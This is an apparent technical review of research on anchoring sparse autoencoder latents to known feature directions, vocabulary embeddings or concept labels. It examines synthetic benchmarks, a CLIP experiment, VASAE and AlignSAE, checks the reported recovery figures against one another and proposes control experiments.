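Five of the seven recovery rates are impossible at a threshold of 0.9, and 0.95 fits the table even less well. No lower threshold fits all the rates either. With 800 features and no anchors, no feature passed although the mean was 0.361, so the threshold must be at least 0.361. With 1,000 features and anchors, 85.5% passed although the mean was only 0.292, so the threshold must be below 0.342.

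Tang and colleagues define both recovery and the mean from the same encoder similarities. The two columns could still describe different things if, for example, recovery was computed from decoder columns and the mean from encoder rows, or if the results came from separate runs.

The table also conflicts with the others. At 1,000 features, it gives a recovery rate of 85.50% for an anchored ReLU SAE, while the main table gives 0% for the same method and number of features. The unanchored means differ too, at 0.254 and 0.205. This gap is much wider than the spread of 0.002 for ReLU across the four interference settings, so Tang and colleagues must have trained the two sets of SAEs differently. A different number of anchors might explain some of the disagreement between the anchored runs, but not the difference between the unanchored runs.

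The score here seems to include the anchors, unlike in the main table. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of features out of the full set, such as 890 of 900, 639 of 1,100 and 120 of 1,400, and most would not if the 100 anchors were excluded. The last row therefore means little even at face value, because if all 100 anchors were among the 120 recovered features, the SAE found only 20 of the other 1,300.

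The last column of the table suggests a less favourable reading, because the reported mean in every row is lower than it would be if the 100 anchors had reached their targets and nothing else had changed. Either many anchored encoder rows stopped well short of their anchors, or the anchored latents reached them and the match for the other features got worse. The means don't rule out some improvement among free latents, but they don't show the large-scale recovery reported in the neighbouring column.

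Anyone who wants to replicate the paper should rerun this experiment first, because it takes little compute and its result would be the paper's most important if correct. A useful rerun would record each feature's similarity, keep anchored and unanchored features separate, and include a ReLU SAE with enough L1 penalty to bring L0 down from the thousands to about ten.

### A harder benchmark

The features in the Linear Representation Bench are independent and equally common, so even clear results on it would not show whether anchoring works on messier data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a synthetic benchmark whose features depend on one another and differ in how common they are. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, and the average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate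 that a billion features would crowd a model the size of Gemma-2-2B to a similar degree.

The base probability that a feature is active falls from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, following a curve like that of word frequencies. To make some features occur together, the generator draws correlated random numbers for each sample, one per feature, and switches on every feature whose number exceeds that feature's threshold. Samples have 34 active features on average.

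In SynthSAEBench, two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time, as with dog breeds in a photograph of a single dog. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Feature absorption can occur between a parent and its child, and SynthSAEBench has thousands of such pairs, while the Linear Representation Bench has none because its features never depend on one another.

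The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made it narrow on purpose because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. In the Linear Representation Bench, by contrast, the SAEs have more latents than features. A narrow SAE cannot represent every feature, so the reconstruction loss rewards latents that blend several features.

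Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measure success differently. Their main recovery score compares decoder columns with the true directions, which avoids encoder rows that tilt to cancel interference. The score matches each latent to only one feature. Suppose one latent points halfway between two perpendicular features and a second latent is perpendicular to both. The mean best-match similarity is 0.71, because the first latent is the best match for both features. With one-to-one matching, one of the features must be matched to the second latent, where the similarity is 0, so the average falls to 0.35.

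They also test how well each latent detects its closest feature, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires). A dictionary can have good directions and still score poorly if its latents fire at the wrong times, and neither of Tang and colleagues' scores would show this.

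Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, with target L0 values between 15 and 45 and five random seeds for every setting. For most SAEs, the variation between seeds was too small to see on their plots. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. JumpReLU had collapsed in Tang and colleagues' main table, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted its penalty automatically during training to reach the intended L0, as they did for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In a variant of the benchmark where feature strengths vary widely, the L1 SAEs had the best directions.

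Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better, while their recovery and F1 scores fell. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the input. This result, on data that Tang and colleagues had no part in designing, supports the basic premise of anchoring that reconstruction is a poor guide to the true features.

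None of the SAEs matched a supervised probe, which is the baseline to beat for concepts known well enough to anchor. Logistic regression trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare five kinds of SAE, none of them anchored, but their benchmark would suit an anchored SAE well. A researcher could anchor some parent features and measure whether their children get their own latents. The feature hierarchy also allows a test of flawed anchors, which the Linear Representation Bench experiments leave out because they use the exact true directions as anchors. Averaging all samples that contain a particular child would give a direction that also includes its parent, as in the earlier collie example. Comparing such anchors with exact ones would show how much the error worsens the results.

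The narrow dictionary could well make the result differ from Tang and colleagues'. An anchor would have to keep a latent on one feature while the reconstruction loss pulls it toward a blend of features, so the strength of the penalty would matter more than in an SAE with more than enough latents. For a fair comparison, the anchored and ordinary SAEs should have the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so training five seeds with anchors and five without would take about three hours.

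## Does anchoring help on a real network?

Tang and colleagues' only test of anchoring on a real network doesn't settle whether it helps. Thirty anchors raised the recovery rate from 0% to about 24%, but the researchers used class averages both as the anchors and to measure recovery. These averages can resemble one another even when the classes have little in common, so a latent anchored to one class may count as recovering several others.

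### The CLIP experiment

Tang and colleagues ran the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on every training image in ImageNet-1K and trained three kinds of SAE on the resulting embeddings. CLIP's true features are unknown, so they used the mean embedding of each of the 1,000 classes as a substitute. A class counts as recovered if at least one encoder row's similarity to the class mean is above the threshold, apparently 0.95.

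| SAE | Recovery without anchors | Recovery with anchors | Mean similarity without | Mean similarity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0% | 24.13% | 0.517 | 0.851 |
| BatchTopK | 0% | 24.13% | 0.508 | 0.847 |
| Matryoshka | 0% | 24.45% | 0.683 | 0.858 |

These gains are far larger than those in the main synthetic comparison, where anchoring never added more than 4.6 points. (It added 1.5 points for a transcoder and 1.3 for a crosscoder.)

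The 30 anchored classes explain little of the gain by themselves. A perfect latent for each would add 3 points to the recovery rate and raise the TopK mean from 0.517 to about 0.53. Either the free latents moved toward hundreds of other class means, or the anchored latents also count as matches for classes other than their own. In their online walkthrough, Tang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that wrong but equally good solutions are an obstacle outside synthetic data. This interpretation assumes that the free latents improved.

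The scores give some support to the other explanation. The mean similarities of the three SAEs differ by up to 0.175 without anchors but by at most 0.011 with them, and two of the recovery rates with anchors are identical. We would expect this if the anchored latents supply most of the matches, because the score would then depend mainly on how close the other class means are to the 30 anchors, which doesn't change with the type of SAE.

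The recovery rates of 24.13% and 24.45% also don't correspond to a whole number of classes, whether out of all 1,000 or the 970 that had no anchor. They may be averages over several runs.

### The image examples

Tang and colleagues also show the images that most strongly activate some latents of the Matryoshka SAEs. With anchoring, one latent responds to African grey parrots, another to American black bears and a third to digital clocks. Without anchoring, one latent responds to dishwashers, file cabinets and chests, and another to slot machines, scoreboards and televisions. Tang and colleagues label these two "Various Boxes" and "Various Screens" and present them as polysemantic.

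The paper gives no rule for choosing the examples and doesn't identify which latents had anchors. African grey, American black bear and digital clock are all ImageNet classes. If these three latents were anchored, the pictures show only that the penalty did what it was designed to do.

The labels also make the examples without anchors look worse than they are. Slot machines, scoreboards and televisions all have lit displays, and a network might well use a general feature for screens. The pictures could therefore show a difference between narrow and broad concepts rather than between true and false features.

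### What a class mean contains

Tang and colleagues assume that every activation is a weighted sum of true features, $x = Fa$. Averaging over class $c$ gives

$$\bar{x}_c = F\,\bar{a}_c,$$

where $\bar{a}_c$ lists the average strength of every feature in that class. The class mean points along a single true feature only if all the other average strengths are zero. For African greys, the mean would also include any features for birds in general, for cages and foliage, and for whatever CLIP represents in every photograph.

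A small example shows how much this last part can matter. Suppose every image has a "photograph" feature at strength 3. Images of African greys also have a parrot feature at strength 1, and images of digital clocks have a clock feature at strength 1. Images of huskies and border collies have a dog feature at strength 1, plus a feature for their own breed at strength ½. All these features are perpendicular to each other.

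If we count only the photograph, parrot and clock features, the parrot and clock means are then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their inner product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.90, although the classes share nothing except being photographs. Subtracting the mean of all images removes the photograph feature and barely changes the other two if each appears in only a few images.

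| Directions compared | Similarity with original means | Similarity after subtracting the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| African grey mean and digital clock mean | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Husky mean and border collie mean | 0.98 | about 0.80 |
| African grey mean and the true parrot feature | 0.32 | about 1 |

At a threshold of 0.95, a latent anchored to the husky mean would also count as recovering border collies. Roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a random draw of 30 classes would include three or four breeds on average. If the anchors for those breeds counted as matches for all 120, they would contribute 12 percentage points, about half of the reported gain.

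The last row of the table shows a problem with the 0% baseline. If an SAE found the true parrot feature exactly, that feature's similarity to the African grey mean would be only 0.32, so the class would count as missed. Many SAEs also subtract a learned constant from each input before encoding it. If that constant is close to the overall mean, the latents describe how an image differs from the average image, and comparing them with uncentred class means makes their scores too low. The ordinary SAEs may have learned good features of CLIP that this score can't detect.

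### How similar are CLIP embeddings to one another?

Published measurements confirm that CLIP embeddings share a substantial component. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, embedded pictures and captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The average similarity was around 0.3 between pictures and between captions, whereas only about 5% of random pairs of directions in 768 dimensions have a similarity above 0.06. Both averages fell to zero after they subtracted the mean and rescaled the embeddings.

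These numbers reflect the shape of CLIP's image embeddings, which Levi and Gilboa (2024) describe in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*. The embeddings form a thin shell around a centre that is not at the origin. A few coordinates have averages that are large compared with how much they vary between images, and these averages carry over into every class mean.

Class means should resemble one another more than single images do, because averaging cancels much of the variation within a class. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, computed class means for ImageNet from 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings and compared them with held-out images. The average similarity between an image and its own class mean was 0.835. For embeddings of length one, this is also roughly the length of the class mean before normalising. Combining it with the 0.3 for image pairs gives an estimate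 for two typical class means:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.835^2} \approx 0.43.$$

The estimate is rough because it mixes two data sets and perhaps two versions of CLIP. If it is about right, the shared component is too small to raise the similarity of a typical pair of classes above 0.95, and false matches would mostly involve closely related classes, such as dog breeds. The mean similarity of 0.85 after anchoring would then be hard to explain unless many free latents had also moved.

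These figures may not apply to Tang and colleagues' data. The standard ViT-B/32 model produces image embeddings of 512 numbers, but they report a dimension of 768, which is the width of the network before its final projection. If they used activations from before that projection, the shared component could be considerably larger or smaller.

Marwood and colleagues' figure of 0.835 is also a useful baseline for the anchored scores. On their embeddings, an untrained dictionary made by copying the embedding of one random photograph from each class would have a mean best-match similarity of at least about 0.835, close to the 0.847 to 0.858 of the anchored SAEs. This dictionary would use only 1,000 of the 16,384 latents, and nobody would regard it as a decomposition of CLIP into features.

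A fixed similarity threshold is a poor test of whether a direction identifies a class. Marwood and colleagues assigned each ImageNet image to the class with the nearest mean and were right 75.1% of the time. When they used text descriptions of the classes instead of means, the average similarity to the correct class fell from 0.835 to 0.24, but accuracy fell only to 70.1%. Recognising a class depends on how its similarity compares with those of other classes, and a component common to all the classes hardly changes that comparison.

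### What a poor anchor does during training

Besides affecting the score, the shared component can harm the SAE. In the example above, a latent anchored to the African grey mean has the direction (3, 1, 0), scaled to length one. It fires at 3.16 on an African grey and at 2.85 on a digital clock, so it is nearly useless as a parrot detector.

Suppose the SAE also has a latent anchored to the digital clock mean. For an African grey, the correct output is (3, 1, 0). The parrot latent produces this, but the clock latent also fires and adds (2.7, 0, 0.9), for a total of (5.7, 1, 0.9). With 30 such anchors, the excess would be much larger. Training then has to move the anchored latents away from their anchors or use free latents to cancel the excess. In a TopK SAE, the anchored latents could also take up many of the k active slots on every image.

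To solve this, both the activations and the anchors have to be centred. If only the activations are centred, the African grey becomes about (0, 1, 0), and a latent with the original anchor fires on it at 0.32 and outputs (0.3, 0.1, 0). That output contains a tenth of the parrot feature and some of a photograph feature that should now be absent. Centring the parrot anchor changes it to (0, 1, 0), and it then reconstructs the centred image correctly.

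Subtracting the overall mean can't remove features that are typical of one class. Suppose 40% of parrot photographs contain a cage, and both features have strength 1 when present. The centred class mean is then about 1 times the parrot feature plus 0.4 times the cage feature. Its cosine similarity with the true parrot feature is still 0.93, but a latent with this direction fires at 0.37 on an empty cage.

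A class can also be narrower than its name. Marwood and colleagues point out that ImageNet's "whiskey jug" class consists of clay jars with distinctive labels, which are only one kind of whiskey jug. A latent anchored to that class could work perfectly on ImageNet's test images and miss most other whiskey jugs.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, whiten the embeddings as well as centring them. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. This stops a few directions with large variation, such as those for dominant objects or backgrounds, from determining every similarity. Class means from the whitened space could serve as anchors for an SAE trained on these embeddings.

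Yu and colleagues then group the whitened embeddings into clusters without using class labels. When they subtracted the direction of a cat cluster from an image's embedding and generated a new picture from the result, the cat disappeared. Their method scored 0.673 on a measure of how well the extracted concepts match human captions, compared with 0.530 for a Matryoshka SAE. The cluster centres could therefore plausibly serve as anchors that need no labels, though a cluster of similar images can contain the same mixture of object and background as an ImageNet class.

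Tang and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on anchor quality. But they use estimated anchors only in the CLIP experiment, where they have no better anchors for comparison.

### The missing controls

The most important control is to compare the 970 other class means with the 30 anchors, which requires only 29,100 inner products and no SAE training. If about 24% of those classes already have a similarity above the threshold with some anchor, the anchored latents alone can produce the reported recovery rate. If almost none do, the case for anchoring becomes much stronger. It would also help to report the best match among free latents separately in the trained SAEs.

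Repeating the experiment with centred activations and centred class means would show how much of the gain depends on the shared component. Both the anchored and the ordinary SAE need to be tested this way, because uncentred means may have made the ordinary SAE look worse than it is.

Another control would replace the class means with averages of randomly mixed images, which contain the shared component but no information about any class. In the example with the photograph feature, such an average has a similarity of 0.949 with both the African grey mean and the digital clock mean, just below the threshold of 0.95. If these anchors raised the score on CLIP nearly as much as real class means did, knowledge of the classes could not explain the gain. A further comparison with thirty random directions would show whether any fixed set of latents changes the result.

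None of these controls would show that the free latents match features CLIP uses, since ImageNet's classes are categories that people chose. A better test would use labels for concepts that are not ImageNet classes, such as colours, textures, indoor scenes or printed text in the picture. The researcher could measure how accurately individual free latents detect these concepts in held-out images, with and without anchoring. Measuring detection accuracy also avoids having to decide which direction is the true one.

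### Implications for language models

Class means may be even less suitable as anchors in a language model, which Tang and colleagues did not test. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) measures embeddings in models of text and other kinds of data, and their average similarity is far higher than that of random vectors. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that embeddings concentrate in a few directions much less in CLIP than in language models that generate text, partly because CLIP's training pushes mismatched images and captions apart.

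The average activation over legal documents could therefore consist mostly of what Llama represents in any text. Anchors made this way for law and cookery might point in almost the same direction. A researcher would have to subtract the average activation over ordinary text from each anchor before using it, then check that the legal latent doesn't activate on recipes.

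## Can a language model's own vocabulary supply the anchors?

A language model's vocabulary can supply an anchor for every latent in an SAE, without labelled examples and with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. It is much less clear whether these anchors are the model's true features, or whether the words attached to them describe when the latents fire.

### Token embeddings as directions

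A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. An embedding therefore has as many entries as the activations an SAE reconstructs, and it points in a direction the model uses, at least at the start. The embedding matrix provides tens of thousands of these directions, one for each token.

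*Discover-then-Name* (2024) used word embeddings to label the latents of an SAE trained on CLIP. After ordinary training, it gave each latent the word whose text embedding was closest to the latent's decoder column. A close match was informative because the SAE's training had not pushed the columns toward words.

Zhang's *VASAE* (Vocabulary-Aligned Sparse Autoencoder), a 2026 ICML workshop paper, moves this step into training. A penalty pulls each decoder column toward the token embedding currently nearest to it, and that token becomes the latent's name.

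### A moving anchor

Let $c_i$ be decoder column $i$ and $w_v$ the embedding of token $v$. The alignment score of latent $i$ is its highest cosine similarity with any token:

$$s_i=\max_v \frac{c_i\cdot w_v}{\|c_i\|\,\|w_v\|}.$$

The training objective adds a penalty for falling short of a perfect score,

$$L_{\text{VASAE}} = L+\lambda\sum_i (1-s_i),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary reconstruction loss. (Averaging over latents instead of summing would only rescale $\lambda$.)

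Because the maximum is taken over the whole vocabulary, a latent can change its anchor during training. Suppose the token "street" has the direction (1, 0) and "corner" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), 53° away. A decoder column starts at 20°, and the data contain a feature at 40°.

| Angle of the column | Similarity to "street" | Similarity to "corner" | Current anchor | $1-s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
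| 20° | 0.94 | 0.84 | street | 0.06 |
| 26.6° | 0.89 | 0.89 | tie | 0.11 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.92 | corner | 0.08 |
| 53.1° | 0.60 | 1.00 | corner | 0 |

At first the penalty pulls the column back toward "street" while the reconstruction loss pulls it toward 40°. If the reconstruction loss is stronger, the column passes 26.6°, its anchor changes to "corner", and both terms then pull it in the same direction. It settles between 40° and 53.1°, depending on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the column never passes 26.6° and ends up near "street". The final name can therefore depend on where the column started.

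That could matter a lot in a real network. If GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest token, and several other tokens would be almost as close. A randomly initialized column would first move toward a token chosen more or less by chance, and each step would widen the gap in similarity between that token and the others.

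Tang and colleagues' penalty ties a few chosen latents to fixed directions by squared distance. VASAE ties every latent, so there are no free latents for the anchors to help. It uses cosine similarity, which leaves the length of a decoder column unconstrained. It also doesn't assign tokens to latents in advance, so a researcher can't know before training which latent, if any, will be called "street".

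VASAE also doesn't apply its penalty to the encoder. This avoids penalizing rows that tilt to cancel interference, like the French row in the earlier example, but it also means the penalty doesn't directly affect when a latent fires.

### Reconstruction hardly changes

Zhang trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual streams of GPT-2-small and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama dictionary had 128,256 latents, matching the size of the model's vocabulary. The anchor weight $\lambda$ was 0.0001 for GPT-2 and 0.005 for Llama, where the smaller value had produced weaker alignment.

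For comparison, Zhang also trained a standard SAE and a "hard-tied" one, whose decoder columns are fixed to the token embeddings. The table gives averages over layers. Variance explained is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Loss recovery measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if the predictions are as good as with the original activation and 0 if they are as bad as with a vector of zeros.

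| Model and measure | Standard SAE | VASAE | Hard-tied decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, variance explained | 0.965 | 0.965 | −0.434 |
| GPT-2-small, loss recovery | 0.975 | 0.975 | −0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, variance explained | 0.931 | 0.931 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loss recovery | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.032 |

The averages combine layers with very different results, but the comparison also holds in individual layers. In a sweep over anchor weights of 0, 0.0001 and 0.005, variance explained went from 0.9938 to 0.9937 in GPT-2's layer 5 and from 0.6141 to 0.6151 in Llama's last layer. Loss recovery in that Llama layer varied more, between 0.630 and 0.643, and was highest at the middle weight. Zhang reports the spread across layers but not across random seeds, so differences this small could be noise.

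Meanwhile, the decoder columns changed greatly. In the standard GPT-2 SAEs, alignment scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, about what random directions would give. With anchoring, between 89% and 94% of columns in layers 0 to 10 scored at least 0.8, and most of those were close to 1. The share fell to 68.5% in layer 11, the last layer. In Llama, it was 92.8% in layer 0, lower in layer 15, and small in layer 31, the last. Zhang chose the 0.8 cutoff after seeing the scores, but for GPT-2 the scores with and without anchoring are so far apart that the exact cutoff matters little.

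This is good evidence for the premise behind anchoring. Two dictionaries with very different columns reconstructed the same activations about equally well, so a researcher could not have used reconstruction quality to choose between them. The GPT-2 results support the premise best. Llama's last layer provides little evidence for it, because few columns there ended up near a token.

### Which latents do the reconstructing?

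In most GPT-2 layers, a dictionary with about 90% of its columns on or near token embeddings reconstructs as well as an ordinary SAE, yet a hard-tied dictionary, with every column exactly on a token embedding, does worse than predicting a constant.

Zhang concludes that the columns need freedom to move. That may be right, but a negative score suggests that something else also went wrong. An SAE with a learned constant term could score zero by switching off all its latents and outputting the average activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze decoder columns at random directions and still explained 43% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The models and the number of active latents differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if token embeddings were so much worse than random vectors. The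 embeddings may share a large common component, or the baseline may have been badly scaled.

In several layers of GPT-2, multiplying the hard-tied SAE's reconstruction directly by the model's output matrix gave the same top token as the original activation more often than multiplying the other SAEs' reconstructions did. But the model's predictions got much worse when the hard-tied SAE's reconstruction was passed through the later layers, which evidently depend on more than the top token.

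Another explanation for the contrast is that the unaligned latents do most of the reconstruction in VASAE. In Llama's layer 0, 119,016 latents pass the cutoff and 9,240 do not. Those 9,240 would be enough for a reasonable SAE on their own, with more than two latents for each of the 4,096 dimensions. If GPT-2's dictionary also has one latent per token, it has between about 3,000 and 5,500 unaligned latents in each of layers 0 to 10, for 768 dimensions.

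Dead latents make this possibility more serious. The alignment share counts every latent, including those that never fire, and the penalty can move a dead latent all the way to a token embedding without worsening reconstruction. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that TopK training tends to produce dead latents because latents compete for a fixed number of places. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard SAEs on the language model Qwen3-8B had between 61% and 83% dead latents when trained without an auxiliary loss to revive them, and almost none with it.

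None of Zhang's metrics counts dead latents. Some aligned latents fire, since they appear in the paper's examples, but the fraction that fire could be anywhere from a small minority to nearly all. Measuring what share of the latents that fire in the trained SAEs are aligned, and how much variance the SAEs explain with all unaligned latents removed, would settle the question.

Many aligned latents also share a nearest token. The 119,016 in Llama's layer 0 have only 77,371 different nearest tokens, so at least 41,645 of them, about a third, duplicate another latent's token. In GPT-2, the aligned latents cover between 53% and 56% of the vocabulary. If two latents' columns each have a similarity of 0.99 with the same embedding, their similarity with each other is at least 0.96. Such latents add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, and the loss barely constrains how much each one contributes,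 so anchoring to a vocabulary can replace one kind of degeneracy with another.

### Why the last layers resist

Token embeddings suit the early layers because the residual stream starts out as an embedding. At the end, the model predicts the next token by multiplying the residual stream by an output matrix, the unembedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices, and Zhang anchored only to the input embeddings.

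In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found a matching pattern in ordinary SAEs. They compared each latent's encoder weights with the input embeddings (the input test) and its decoder weights with the unembedding (the output test). A latent passed a test if its highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group, such as variants of one word. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents passed the input test in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share passing the output test rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Unembedding directions would therefore be natural anchors for Llama's late layers, but Zhang did not test them there.

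The middle layers may have no suitable vocabulary of either kind. A concept such as "this text is in French" is relevant to thousands of tokens but not close to any one of them. The penalty would be nearly at its maximum for a latent that represented this concept correctly, and almost zero for one that had drifted to the nearest French word.

### A name is not a feature

The VASAE objective doesn't favour true features over other directions in the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary had four tokens whose embeddings were exactly the columns of the earlier rotated dictionary, $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$. The SAE would reconstruct every input, the penalty would be zero and every latent would have a name, but the recovery rate would be 0% at a threshold of 0.9.

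Even randomly chosen directions can do well on the usual measures. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B whose decoder columns had to stay at least 0.8 similar to their random starting directions. They estimated that the chance of any of the 73,728 columns being able to reach a given feature direction was below $10^{-315}$. The constrained SAE still explained 78.5% of the variance, compared with 85.2% for an unconstrained one, and scored about the same on a test of editing facts (0.728 against 0.720). When the required similarity was 0.95, it explained 69.1% of the variance.

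VASAE lost less accuracy than this, but that doesn't mean tokens are better anchors than random directions, because the two methods constrain columns differently. Korznikov and colleagues strictly limited every column and assigned its anchor, whereas a column in VASAE can be anchored to any token or to none.

A fairer control would apply one random rotation to the whole embedding matrix and train VASAE on the result. The rotated vectors would keep their lengths and their similarities to one another but lose their connection to the model's tokens. If reconstruction and alignment were just as good, the vocabulary's meaning would have contributed nothing to either. For a more direct test, a researcher could use synthetic data, mix true features with decoys in the list of anchors, and count how often the latents converge to the true ones.

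### Does the name describe when the latent fires?

A latent's nearest token describes its decoder column, but not necessarily the inputs that activate the latent. Checking whether it does requires examining those inputs, and Zhang reports no systematic test of this. Zhang states on the project page that a token name is "not a complete semantic explanation" and doesn't guarantee that the named concept appears whenever the latent fires.

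Zhang instead offers a handful of case studies. One uses a sentence about a cafe on Baker Street, around the corner from an avenue. At each token, Zhang subtracts every latent's average activation over the sentence, so that latents active throughout don't dominate, and shows the name of the aligned latent that then stands out most. In GPT-2's shallow and middle layers, the names include "located", "Street", "around" and "corner". The names fit similarly well for a self-introduction and a sentence about an award. Llama's names fit in layer 0, fit less consistently in layer 15, and mostly don't fit in layer 31. *VASAE*'s abstract describes many of the names as relevant to nearby input tokens.

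These examples have no baseline, and a simple one might do equally well in early layers. The residual stream at "Street" still contains much of the embedding of "Street", so comparing the activation directly with the embedding matrix could produce the same word without an SAE.

Tests on ordinary SAEs give reason for caution. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had one language model describe a latent and another write five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five sentences activated the latent more strongly on average than the other five. Descriptions based on the token embeddings that best matched the decoder column passed for 13% of latents in GPT-2-small and 12% in Llama 3.1 8B. Descriptions based on the texts that most strongly activated each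 latent passed for 44% and 47%, on a different sample.

VASAE's latents might do better, since their columns are much closer to a token. But a column can move onto a token embedding without any change in the inputs that activate the latent. A latent can also fire on a single token without having a column near that token's embedding. *Tokenized SAEs Infusing Per Token Biases*, a LessWrong post, reports that ordinary SAEs tend to learn latents that fire almost exclusively on one token, yet Zhang's standard SAEs had no columns near a token embedding. To free the latents to represent other things, the post gives the decoder a lookup table indexed by the current token. On GPT-2-small, SAEs with this table generally reached the same language-model loss about eight times faster than ordinary SAEs.

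Names taken from the decoder may be more useful for predicting a latent's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the unembedding were better than activation-based ones at identifying text generated with the latent turned up. Liu and Deng switched latents off in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing latents that had a coherent group of output tokens with latents of matched size that did not. Removing the latent with the coherent group changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The same test would suit VASAE, where every latent already has a token to check.

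## What happens when concept labels, not directions, are used as anchors?

Training on concept labels can make a chosen latent fire for a chosen concept with near-perfect accuracy. But there is almost no evidence that these methods also improve the free latents, and the degeneracy would decrease only if they did. Anyone who can label a concept can also compute a direction for it without training an SAE, which is simpler.

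### What a label constrains

VASAE constrains decoder columns and leaves open when the latents fire. A label does the reverse. The researcher marks which inputs contain a concept, and training penalizes the latent assigned to that concept for disagreeing with the marks:

$$L_{\text{label}} = L + \lambda \sum_x \ell\bigl(z_i(x),\ y_i(x)\bigr).$$

Here $y_i(x)$ is 1 if input $x$ contains concept $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch, for example as a squared difference.

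With concept labels, the added loss term contains no target direction. It affects the encoder row only through the latent's activations and has no direct effect on the decoder column, which depends on the reconstruction loss. With ReLU, the term also gives no gradient to a latent that never fires, whereas a direction anchor does.

Leaving the encoder row free helps when concepts overlap. In the French contract example, an untilted encoder row fires on purely legal text, so a label pushes the row toward its correct tilt, while a direction anchor pulls it away.

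However, a latent can match its labels for the wrong reason. As with class means, if parrots and cages often appear together, a latent anchored to the label "parrot" may learn to respond partly to cages.

Labels also allow absorption. In the earlier example, a border collie activates a general dog direction $p$ and a collie direction $c$. Suppose the researcher labels only collies, and the anchored latent fires at 1 on them and at 0 on other dogs. Two dictionaries match these labels and reconstruct every dog exactly.

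| Dictionary | The free dog latent fires on | Decoder column of the collie latent |
|---|---|---|
| True | all dogs | $c$ |
| Absorbed | all dogs except collies | $p + c$ |

As before, an L1 penalty favours the absorbed dictionary. A direction anchor at $c$ would rule it out, but the collie labels don't.

### AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tie latents to the attribute that a question is about. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Every question is about one of these six attributes. The SAE takes the activation at the question's last token as input, so each training example has exactly one label.

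The SAE has six anchored latents, one per attribute, and 10,000 free ones. It trains for 100 passes through the data on reconstruction loss alone, then for another 500 with four terms added to that loss.

| Added term | Weight | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.001 | the total activation of the free latents |
| Alignment | 1 | anchored latents that point to the wrong attribute |
| Orthogonality | 0.01 | covariance between anchored and free latents |
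| Value | 0.5 | failure to predict the answer's first token from the anchored latent's activation |

If the question asks for attribute $r$, the alignment loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}}.$$

The loss depends only on the differences between the six activations. Adding 3 to all of them doesn't change it, so the right latent has to be the strongest, but the others can still be active. The loss also has no option for a text that concerns none of the six attributes. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that the birth-city latent would stay inactive on ordinary text.

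In layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the strongest anchored latent was the right one for every test question with familiar wording. For wordings held out of training, such as "alma mater" instead of "college", it was right 91.2% of the time. In the first layer, accuracy on the test questions was 23.8%, not far above the 16.7% expected by chance.

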